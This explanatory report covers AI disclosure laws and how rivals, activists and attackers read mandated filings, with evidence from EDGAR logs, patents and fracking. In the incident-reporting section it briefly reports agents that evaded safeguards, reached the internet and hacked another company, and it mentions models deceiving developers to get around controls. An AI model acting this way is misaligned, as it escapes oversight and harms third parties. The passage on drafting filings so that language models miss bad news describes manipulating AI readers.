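# Who uses mandatory AI disclosures against the companies that publish them: competitors, activists and attackers

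## What AI developers must publish and what they may withhold

Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a company to publish or give to an authority. Governments have long required it in finance, product safety and environmental protection, and now require it of AI developers. California requires the largest developers to publish their rules for managing severe risks and a report on each new model, and nearly every developer of generative AI to describe its training data. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and keep a more detailed technical file for regulators. New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws that start to apply in 2027.

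Legislators wrote these disclosure duties with the public in mind, but a company's opponents can read the disclosures too. A competitor can search a safety report for hints about how a rival trains its models. A campaign group can compare a company's promises with its conduct, a copyright owner can look for evidence to support a lawsuit, and a hacker can look for weak points. These are all examples of adversarial use, meaning the use of a disclosure by a reader whose aims conflict with those of the company that made it. Adversarial use may be lawful and good for the public, and sometimes it is what the legislature hoped for. Whether the gain in accountability outweighs what rivals and attackers learn depends first on what the documents contain.

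Some mandatory disclosures are not published. For example, a developer may have to report a dangerous incident to a state office, which keeps the report confidential. An opponent can see it only if someone leaks it, a court orders its release or the office passes it on. The laws also often allow passages to be redacted from public documents on certain grounds.

### California's SB 53

The main American law of this kind is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 puts into law. Committee staff at the California Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie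 Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and uses that evidence to write better policy later.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must issue a short report with each model and report serious incidents. Most other duties, and the fines, apply only to large frontier developers.

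A large developer must publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute), which is its set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A risk is severe if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

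The act lists ten subjects a framework must cover. Outside readers will probably care most about the capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Other subjects include the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the response to incidents, and the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The developer must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of any material change, it must publish the new version with a justification.

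California lets each developer choose its own thresholds, but a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings. SB 53 added a common list of contents and a legal consequence for departing from a published framework. A campaign group that spots a gap between a developer's framework and its conduct can now allege a breach of the law, although only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

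The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Most large developers already publish a system card with each model, describing its tested abilities, risks and safeguards. The act accepts a system card in place of a separate report.

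A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

#### Redaction

A developer can keep much out of the public documents without redacting anything, because the act requires a description of the company's "approaches" and "summaries" of its assessments but sets no minimum level of detail. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

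If a sensitive detail does belong in the document, the developer may remove it where that is necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

A fifth ground covers redactions needed to comply with another federal or state law. The developer does not need official approval before redacting, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

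A company might describe how it guards its model weights and name its monitoring tools, which would help a thief. The company can delete the names on cybersecurity grounds, but it should then state that it has removed details of its security tools, so readers still know that the passage exists and roughly what it was about. The trade secret and security grounds protect companies against competitors and attackers, but nothing in the list lets a company delete a passage because it is embarrassing or because a plaintiff or campaign group could use it.

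#### Incident reports

Developers report serious failures to the authorities in confidence. A frontier developer of either size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request government documents, does not apply to these reports, to the summaries on internal use or to reports from whistleblowing employees. The Legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the Attorney General may still share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the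 risks to trade secrets and security.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which company had which failure.

California's law to collect reports of critical safety incidents defines them narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had slipped past its safeguards, got onto the internet and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's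 position was that this event, the best-known AI incident of the year, did not meet the reporting threshold.

On 15 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Three days later the state government recommended expanding incident reporting, setting baseline safety standards and requiring independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53's disclosure rules stand as enacted for now. Governor Newsom has already signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors.

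### Summaries of training data

A training data summary is a public description of the kinds and sources of data that a developer used to train a model. California requires one under Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which, like SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 but covers far more developers. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, whatever the company's size. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires the developer to post the documentation on its website before making a system available to Californians, and the duty also covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The vendor Securiti lists three exemptions: systems solely for security and integrity, systems for operating aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal entities.

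The main disclosure is a "high-level summary" of the datasets under twelve headings. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 has no redaction clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law leaves "high-level" undefined, doesn't mention trade secrets and provides no compliance mechanism. Any protection for developers comes from the vague wording, which the legislature chose on purpose. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says that an earlier version required a description of each dataset, and that legislators replaced it because they worried that competitors could infer exactly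 which data a model had learned from. The firm doubts that a single collective summary satisfies the law, and asks whether a list of sources that doesn't show who supplied what could be enough.

The vagueness of the training data law leaves outside readers worse off in one respect than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its safety framework has to show that something is missing, but a thin training data summary may look the same as a complete one. Developers also have reason to dislike the vagueness, and Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court.

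Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give different information to the public, regulators and companies that build products on the models. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office (the European Commission's enforcement body) or national authorities, which must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documentation of what it can and cannot do.

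The European Commission adopted a standard form for the public summary on 24 July 2025, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, generally the top 10% of domain names by volume of scraped content, with a lighter rule for small companies. This is more specific than anything AB 2013 clearly demands, because a publisher can look for its own domain name in the list. The form does not require a full inventory of datasets, and the Commission designed it to take account of trade secrets.

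Article 53 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. According to REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*, a provider that fails to publish the summary can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that the 2026 agreement to amend the act did not change the August 2026 date, although industry had asked for more time. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

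The EU leans towards confidential reporting on severe risks. Providers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them adversarially and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the office their safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks in full, apart from redactions.

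### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and its approach to redaction follows California's. Large frontier developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The law firm Davis Polk adds that they must also file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

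The larger difference is who enforces the law. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, so the department could expand what a filing must contain without a new statute.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower duties and disclosures to the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The firm regards the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all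 three.

### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks, system cards or training data summaries. General laws cover some incidents and safety claims, as the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states have laws on notifying people of breaches that expose certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may still have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

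The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the access comes with confidentiality and intellectual property protections, so it does not lead to any public disclosure.

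The federal government could also undo state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

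As of early December 2026, the main documents and the rules for withholding are as follows.

| Document | Legal source | Public or confidential | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, California | Public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws; developer must describe and justify each |
| Transparency report or system card | SB 53, California | Public | Same as for the safety framework |
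| Summary of risks from internal use | SB 53, California | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | No redaction clause; exempt from public records requests |
| Critical safety incident report | SB 53, California | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No redaction clause for the report; the state must keep trade secrets and security details out of the summary |
| Training data summary | AB 2013, California | Public | No redaction clause; "high-level" wording limits the detail |
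| Public summary of training content | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Public | No redaction clause; the template limits detail to protect trade secrets |
| Technical documentation | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Confidential, to the AI Office and national authorities on request | No redaction clause; authorities must keep it confidential |
| Safety framework | RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Public | Modelled on SB 53 |

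## Who opens the filings

A safety framework or system card can help a developer's opponents or the public only if they open it or hear about it from someone who has. The best records of who reads mandatory disclosures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must send the SEC annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events, which it publishes in a free online database called EDGAR. EDGAR's servers log requests for files.

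### How researchers count readers

A team at the University of Notre Dame requested the logs under the Freedom of Information Act in 2013, and the SEC then began posting them online. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a web page that the agency still updates, offers logs from January 2003 to June 2017 and from May 2020 to June 2025. The logs for the period in between are no longer available, some older files are missing, and the later logs contain less information. The main attempts to identify readers use the earlier logs.

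Each row of the log gives the date and time of a request, the company and filing requested, and the internet address it came from. *Understanding Financial Information Seeking Behavior from User Interactions with Company Filings* (Ariannezhad, Yahya and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a row showing a request from 203.24.7.aba for an Amazon filing at 12:09:41 on 1 October 2009. The SEC replaces the last of the address's four numbers with three letters. It always uses the same letters for the same number, so a researcher can follow one address over many years without knowing exactly which address it is.

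Organisations usually register their internet addresses in a public directory, so researchers can often work out who made a request even when the last number of the address is hidden. Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, did this for hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. They took fund names from a commercial database and looked them up in the directory's 2014 and 2017 snapshots and in a historical list covering 2006 to 2017. They then checked when each fund held each address and searched the logs for requests from addresses with the same first three numbers. A fund often registers all 256 addresses that share those three numbers, in which case the hidden number makes no difference. Where a fund holds only some of them, the other holders often have nothing to do with finance and are unlikely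 to be reading company filings. Their final sample had 557 funds.

The logs miss investors who read the same filings on Bloomberg and other commercial services, so Crane and colleagues could not observe them. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, point out that a data vendor may download a filing once and pass it on to hundreds of clients, which would look like a single reader in the log. The logs can also overcount readers, since one analyst may open the same filing from several addresses. A request also doesn't show whether anyone read the document or what they did with it.

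The biggest difficulty is that programs download filings in bulk and mostly don't identify themselves, so researchers have to guess which requests came from people. The Notre Dame team treat an address as a robot on any day when it makes 50 or more downloads. Removing robots, index pages and failed requests cut their logs for 2003 to 2015 from more than 15 billion rows to about 220 million, although some of the reduction comes from combining each day's views of a filing into one row.

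Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, count an address as a machine only on days when it downloads filings by more than 50 different companies. They prefer this looser rule because a limit of 50 requests would class almost all downloads in the most recent years as automated. The choice of rule can change the results a lot. Du and Tang note that a strict filter removes worthless crawlers but also data vendors with hundreds of clients.

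### Many occasional visitors and a few regulars

By the usual measures, few people open a typical filing. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) studied EDGAR's request logs from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it was filed. They concluded that investors generally don't do fundamental research, which means studying a company's business and accounts to judge what its shares are worth. The count alone is weak support for that conclusion and is better treated as a rough minimum, because it misses everyone who read the report through another service.

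Readers also differ widely in how often they use EDGAR. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) found that in 2008–2011 the average user came only a few times per quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. Traffic was higher around earnings announcements, acquisitions and restatements (corrections to published accounts), and for companies whose shares had performed badly.

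Ariannezhad and colleagues found a similar split over a longer period, February 2003 to June 2017. More than half of the 50.2 million users came for a single session. The most active 10% accounted for about 75% of all sessions, and a user needed only four sessions in 14 years to belong to that group. Even in that group, half the users looked at filings from six companies or fewer.

A low average readership does little to protect a company from a determined critic or competitor, who needs only one person to read a document closely.

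### Analysts, hedge funds and government agencies

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares. Gibbons, Iliev and Kalodimos, in *Analyst Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, linked addresses in the logs to brokerage firms and found that analysts used EDGAR for 24% of the updates to their estimates, viewing eight filings on average. Analysts who used EDGAR made more accurate forecasts than their peers. Investors who followed their recommendations also earned unusually high returns, even when the analysts had looked at old filings. The share of updates that drew on filings is probably higher than 24%, since analysts can also read filings elsewhere.

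Hedge funds seem to profit from reading filings too. Crane and colleagues compared funds that had opened at least one filing with funds that had opened none. In the following month, the readers earned higher returns than their exposure to common market risks would predict, by the equivalent of about 1.5% a year. Because good funds might read more, the researchers also compared each fund with itself over time. Funds still did better after periods in which they had opened filings.

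Only 7% of the funds in the sample used programs to download large numbers of filings, and those funds didn't account for the profits. When hedge funds opened a company's filings, news about that company was more likely to follow, including news of bankruptcies and legal action. Crane and colleagues infer that the funds already had private information, which may have been legal, and used the filings to make sense of it.

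If they are right, the counterfactual value of a disclosure, meaning what a reader could not have learned without it, depends on what the reader already knows. A sentence that means little to the public may be very informative to a specialist. For example, a rival AI laboratory with its own experimental results might learn more from a system card than an ordinary user of the model would.

Researchers have used the same method to identify the Internal Revenue Service, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and companies reading their rivals' filings. An institutional investor told Crane and colleagues that it had built trading strategies from the logs themselves, using the records of who was looking at what.

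### Surveys of patent readers

Patents are another kind of mandated disclosure. An inventor gets a temporary exclusive right to an invention in return for publishing a description detailed enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Many patent scholars have argued that researchers don't read these descriptions. They say the legal language is confusing, and that reading patents is risky because American courts can award higher damages for knowing infringement.

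The legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette tested this by surveying 211 nanotechnology researchers, and described the results in an article for IPWatchdog, a patent law website. Of the 211, 64% had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons, 60% found something technically useful. Some said patents contained laboratory recipes they couldn't find in the published literature. Only three of the 211 appeared to avoid patents because of the legal risk, although people who do so may be reluctant to admit it.

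Only 38% of the people who had read patents thought that others could reproduce the inventions from them. Ouellette and former colleagues also examined nanotechnology patents. They found useful information that was not in scientific papers, but thought many of the patents lacked details needed to reproduce the invention.

*Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017), a later survey of more fields, found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry used patents for technical information more than researchers in other fields. This may be partly because chemical patents often describe many compounds that appear nowhere else. Again, few researchers avoided patents for fear of liability.

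These results suggest that technical specialists will read even a badly written legal document if it helps with their work. The comparison with AI is limited, because patent law requires enough detail to reproduce an invention. SB 53 and AB 2013 require only summaries from developers, which give a competing engineer much less to copy.

### The argument that mandated disclosure goes unread

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure usually fails. They focus on disclosures to ordinary people, such as loan documents, medical consent forms and website terms of use. These can fail if lawmakers choose the wrong information, if companies present it unclearly, or if recipients don't read it, don't understand it or don't use it to make a better decision.

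Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandatory disclosure normally fails, because most people have little time or desire to study documents on unfamiliar subjects. Longer forms give people more to absorb, and shorter forms don't solve the problem because people receive so many each year. Legislators still keep adding disclosures, which cost the state little and provoke less opposition than direct regulation.

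The low counts from EDGAR fit this argument. The standard reply is that most shareholders never open an annual report, but analysts and fund managers do, and their trades and recommendations carry the information into the share price. Evidence from EDGAR also supports this reply. Drake and colleagues found that share prices reflected earnings news more efficiently when more people obtained information from the database. That helps shareholders who have read nothing, because they are more likely to buy and sell at a fair price.

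How well a disclosure informs the public depends on whether anyone has a reason to read it. Securities analysts are paid to read company accounts, while nobody makes a career of studying one hospital's consent forms. AI disclosures fall between the two. Every reader sees the same system card, so one careful reader can inform thousands of others, but far fewer people are paid to read system cards than to read company accounts.

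Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about the people a disclosure is supposed to help, but opponents choose to read and have something to gain. If intended readers ignore a document while competitors and attackers study it, a disclosure law could burden the company without making it much more accountable. Whether this happens with AI depends heavily on whether journalists, researchers and watchdog groups read as diligently as rivals do.

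### Software as a reader

Software now does much of the reading. Cao and colleagues found that machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads of these reports. Half of the ten busiest machine downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading: Renaissance Technologies, Two Sigma, Point72, Citadel and D.E. Shaw.

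Companies have adapted their filings to this audience. Cao and colleagues scored how easily a program could process each filing, for example whether it could separate tables from text and extract the numbers. Companies that could expect more machine downloads, based on their earlier filings, produced more machine-readable documents. Other downloads showed no such relationship.

They also found that companies changed their wording. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that have a negative meaning in finance, and many investors began using it in software that judges the tone of filings. Companies with many machine readers then cut their use of the listed words, compared with companies that had few. They made no similar change to words on an older, general-purpose list compiled at Harvard. The change began only after the new list appeared, so companies were most likely trying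 to look better to the software.

Language models let people without a hedge fund's budget automate the reading of filings. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reported that investors use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to compare a company's filings across years, and that some companies draft filings so that models will miss or understate unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students practise such drafting. They may reorder the sections of an annual report but not rewrite them. Reordering works because some models give less weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

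Language models answer questions about filings much more accurately when they are given the right passage. Du and Tang tested six models on 432 numerical questions about SEC filings, presenting the information in twelve different ways. Answers were 47.2% accurate when a keyword search chose the passages and 99.5% accurate when the researchers supplied the exact text containing the answer. Presenting the same facts as structured data, with a label on each number, raised accuracy only to 99.6%. The models had little trouble understanding the filings in these tasks, and most of their errors came from failing to find the relevant part or to reconstruct a table. Questions that require judgement, such as whether a company has quietly weakened a promise, may be harder.

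Filings also reach language models as training data. *The Stanford EDGAR Filings Dataset* (Bettencourt, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) converts SEC filings into a format suited to this use. A model trained on such data could answer a question about a company without opening the filing, so the EDGAR log would show no request.

Cheap automated reading weakens the argument that disclosures can be too long for readers to use. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, told Bloomberg Government that the SEC was seeking to cut back disclosures just as readers became able to handle more. The same tools work on AI companies' documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system in which language models collected the public documentation for 50 AI models and scored its completeness, for less than $3 in total. A campaign group could scan every developer's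 documents for gaps at a similar price, and a competitor could just as easily search them for technical details.

### What is known about readers of AI documents

System cards have no public request log like EDGAR's. Developers publish the cards, and the training data summaries California requires, on their own websites, so only they can see the traffic. Even a researcher with access to the traffic would struggle to count readers, because anyone can save, forward or repost a PDF.

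The nearest thing to a download study is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which examined model cards, the short descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately, which suggests that at least some users looked at the cards. But the study counted downloads of models, not views of cards, and people choosing a free model to build on aren't typical of the audience for a 200-page safety report.

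*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct, if rough, answer from a survey of 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the 250 ordinary users, 29% had heard of system cards or used them, compared with 73% of the 94 people who build AI products and 68% of the 56 policymakers and policy experts. Users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did. Of all 400 respondents, 112 couldn't say whether the AI tool they used provided any information on training data.

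These figures overstate readership, because someone can know that system cards exist without opening one. The researchers also recruited policymakers largely through their own contacts, who may be better informed than most officials. Still, the gap between professionals and the public is large and resembles the one on EDGAR. Smith and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents worked for competitors or campaign groups, or what they did with the cards, so the survey can't show how much of the reading is adversarial.

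The figure of 28.4 requests per annual report is a poor guide to how many people read a leading developer's system card. EDGAR holds filings from more than 600,000 companies, most of them obscure. Only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, and each of their major releases attracts wide press coverage. Their system cards probably have far more readers than the average annual report, though most of them may look at only a few pages.

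Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Part of the growth reflects a wider range of tests, but few people outside the field will read 200 pages about one model.

Many people learn what a system card contains from someone else. The software developer Simon Willison publishes notes on new cards on his blog. In Willison (2025), *System Card*, he picked out the "particularly spicy" parts of a 120-page card for two Claude models and linked to the PDF because he could find no web page for it. Research centres do more systematic comparisons. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and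 Google, to assess how much each company disclosed and how far outsiders could verify it.

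## How rivals use securities filings and patents

Many of the companies that researchers can identify on EDGAR use it to read about their competitors. Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2017 that he read the annual reports of Amazon and Apple when he wanted to understand in depth what they were doing. *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) opens by quoting him, then follows filings from publication to rivals' business decisions.

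### Companies reading one another's annual reports

Bernard and colleagues matched the addresses in EDGAR's logs to listed companies. They identified rivals using a classification based on the product descriptions in annual reports. Their main sample has 579 companies that read filings and 252,370 observations from 2004 to 2015. Each observation is the number of one company's filings that a particular rival downloaded in a year.

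Companies read few of their rivals' filings, with a median of zero per rival each year and an average of about one. These figures are low partly because the classification of rivals is broad enough to include minor competitors. Companies read more about industry leaders, firms with similar products and firms based nearby.

The sample leans towards large, profitable companies because their internet addresses are easier to identify. Bernard and colleagues built a second sample, about five times larger, by assuming that people look up their own employer more than any other company. Users at Apple's addresses, for example, searched for Apple's filings about ten times as often as for Alphabet's, which came second. Much the same factors were associated with more reading in both samples.

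#### What makes companies read about rivals

Bernard and colleagues expected companies with more investment opportunities to read more about their rivals, because managers choosing between projects have more use for the information. To test this, they looked for events that reduced some companies' opportunities for reasons unrelated to how much those companies read about rivals.

One such event was the Budget Control Act of 2011, which cut US government spending and lowered expectations of future growth. The researchers compared companies that had earned more than 5% of their 2010 revenue from federal contracts with other companies. The contractors' reading of rivals' filings fell by about 59% relative to the rest between 2008–2010 and 2011–2013.

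They also found that domestic manufacturers read about 13% fewer of their rivals' filings in the two years after a sharp cut in import tariffs exposed them to more foreign competition.

The two tests are fairly good evidence that investment opportunities cause companies to read about rivals. They aren't conclusive, because a contractor that laid off staff in 2011 might have opened fewer filings for that reason. They also don't show what effects the reading has.

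#### What companies do after reading

The evidence on the effects of reading rivals' filings is correlational. When a company read about five more of a rival's filings a year (one standard deviation), its odds of buying that rival the next year were 55% to 61% higher. The chance was still small, because companies rarely buy any particular rival.

Downloads rose in the months before a deal and peaked in the month of the announcement, at five to six times the earlier level. The buyer's staff probably opened many of these filings because they already had the deal in mind. Downloads therefore predict acquisitions well, but the study can't show that a company bought a rival because of something in its filings.

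A company's filings can also help buyers of other companies. Private companies in the United States don't have to publish accounts, and buyers seem to read the filings of listed companies in the same industry instead. Firms that read a listed company's filings were more likely to buy a private company in its industry. This link was stronger when the buyer came from a different line of business.

When a company read more about a rival than usual, its capital and research spending, relative to company size, also moved closer to the rival's over the following year. The finding for research spending is weaker because it depends partly on a few extreme values.

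A company that read more of a close rival's filings tended to differentiate its products, describing them in terms less similar to the rival's a year later. Bernard and colleagues suggest that Amazon, for instance, could use Netflix's filings to judge how much to spend on streaming while choosing different programmes, such as sport. Among companies with less similar products, more reading was more likely to be associated with imitation.

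These comparisons follow the same pair of companies over time, so lasting differences between pairs can't explain the results, but a change of strategy could. A company that has decided to enter a new market may read its rivals' filings and change its spending at the same time, even if the filings didn't influence its decision.

It is also unclear how much a company loses by publishing a filing. A rival that matches the company's investment may become a stronger competitor, but one that develops different products leaves the company with less direct competition.

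### Copying investment managers' trades

Copying is easier to measure among investment managers because their decisions are purchases and sales of shares. Managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter on Form 13F. *Copycat Skills and Disclosure Costs* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2018) tracked investment companies that opened one another's reports on EDGAR.

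Two managers may buy the same shares because they have read the same news, so the researchers compared managers who had opened a peer's report with managers who had not. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they say that the correlation with the peer's trades was about 22.3% higher among those who had opened the report. Copying may not explain the whole gap, since managers could be more likely to look up peers whose strategies they already share.

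The copied trades earned 5.5% a year more than the other trades in the same reports, after adjusting for risk. Copiers were evidently good at picking the best investments from long lists of holdings. The most successful copiers were sophisticated investors who also studied companies' annual and quarterly reports.

A manager who wants a large stake may build it up over several quarters to avoid driving up the price. When the 13F report reveals the first purchases, copiers buy too, and the manager has to pay more for the rest.

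Managers with more copiers performed worse afterwards. The damage was greater when they took longer to build positions, when investors had little other information about the shares, and when the copiers were skilled. Managers without skilled copiers suffered no measurable loss. Copying by automated programs did less damage than copying by people.

Hedge funds can ask the SEC to keep some holdings confidential for a time. Other managers were less likely to follow the disclosed trades of funds that made such requests, and when managers did follow those trades, the funds lost little.

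A 13F report harms the manager who files it mainly by revealing an unfinished plan. A system card usually appears when the model is already on sale, so it reveals less about the developer's plans. A revised safety framework might reveal more. If a developer adds a threshold for a new ability, competitors could infer that it expects its models to gain that ability soon.

### Copying the chemicals used in fracking

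The closest older parallel to an AI disclosure law comes from the shale gas industry. In fracking, drillers pump water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. The chemicals affect how much gas a well produces, and many companies kept their mixtures secret. By 2015, 18 US states had required drillers to publish which chemicals they used, largely because people worried about drinking water. As with AI, the technology was changing quickly and its risks were poorly understood, and most states preferred disclosure to a ban.

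Pennsylvania provided an unusually good test of what rivals did with this information. For more than a year, drillers had to report their chemicals to the regulator, but competitors could rarely get the reports. The state later made them easy to find online. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing?*, obtained the earlier reports, partly through public records requests, so they could compare the chemicals drillers used before and after rivals could see the reports.

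Once the reports were public, drillers' mixtures became more alike. Drillers whose mixtures resembled those of the most productive companies got more gas from their wells, but only when the successful wells appeared in the public records. They also needed to know that the well they copied was in the same part of the state, because the shale differs between regions.

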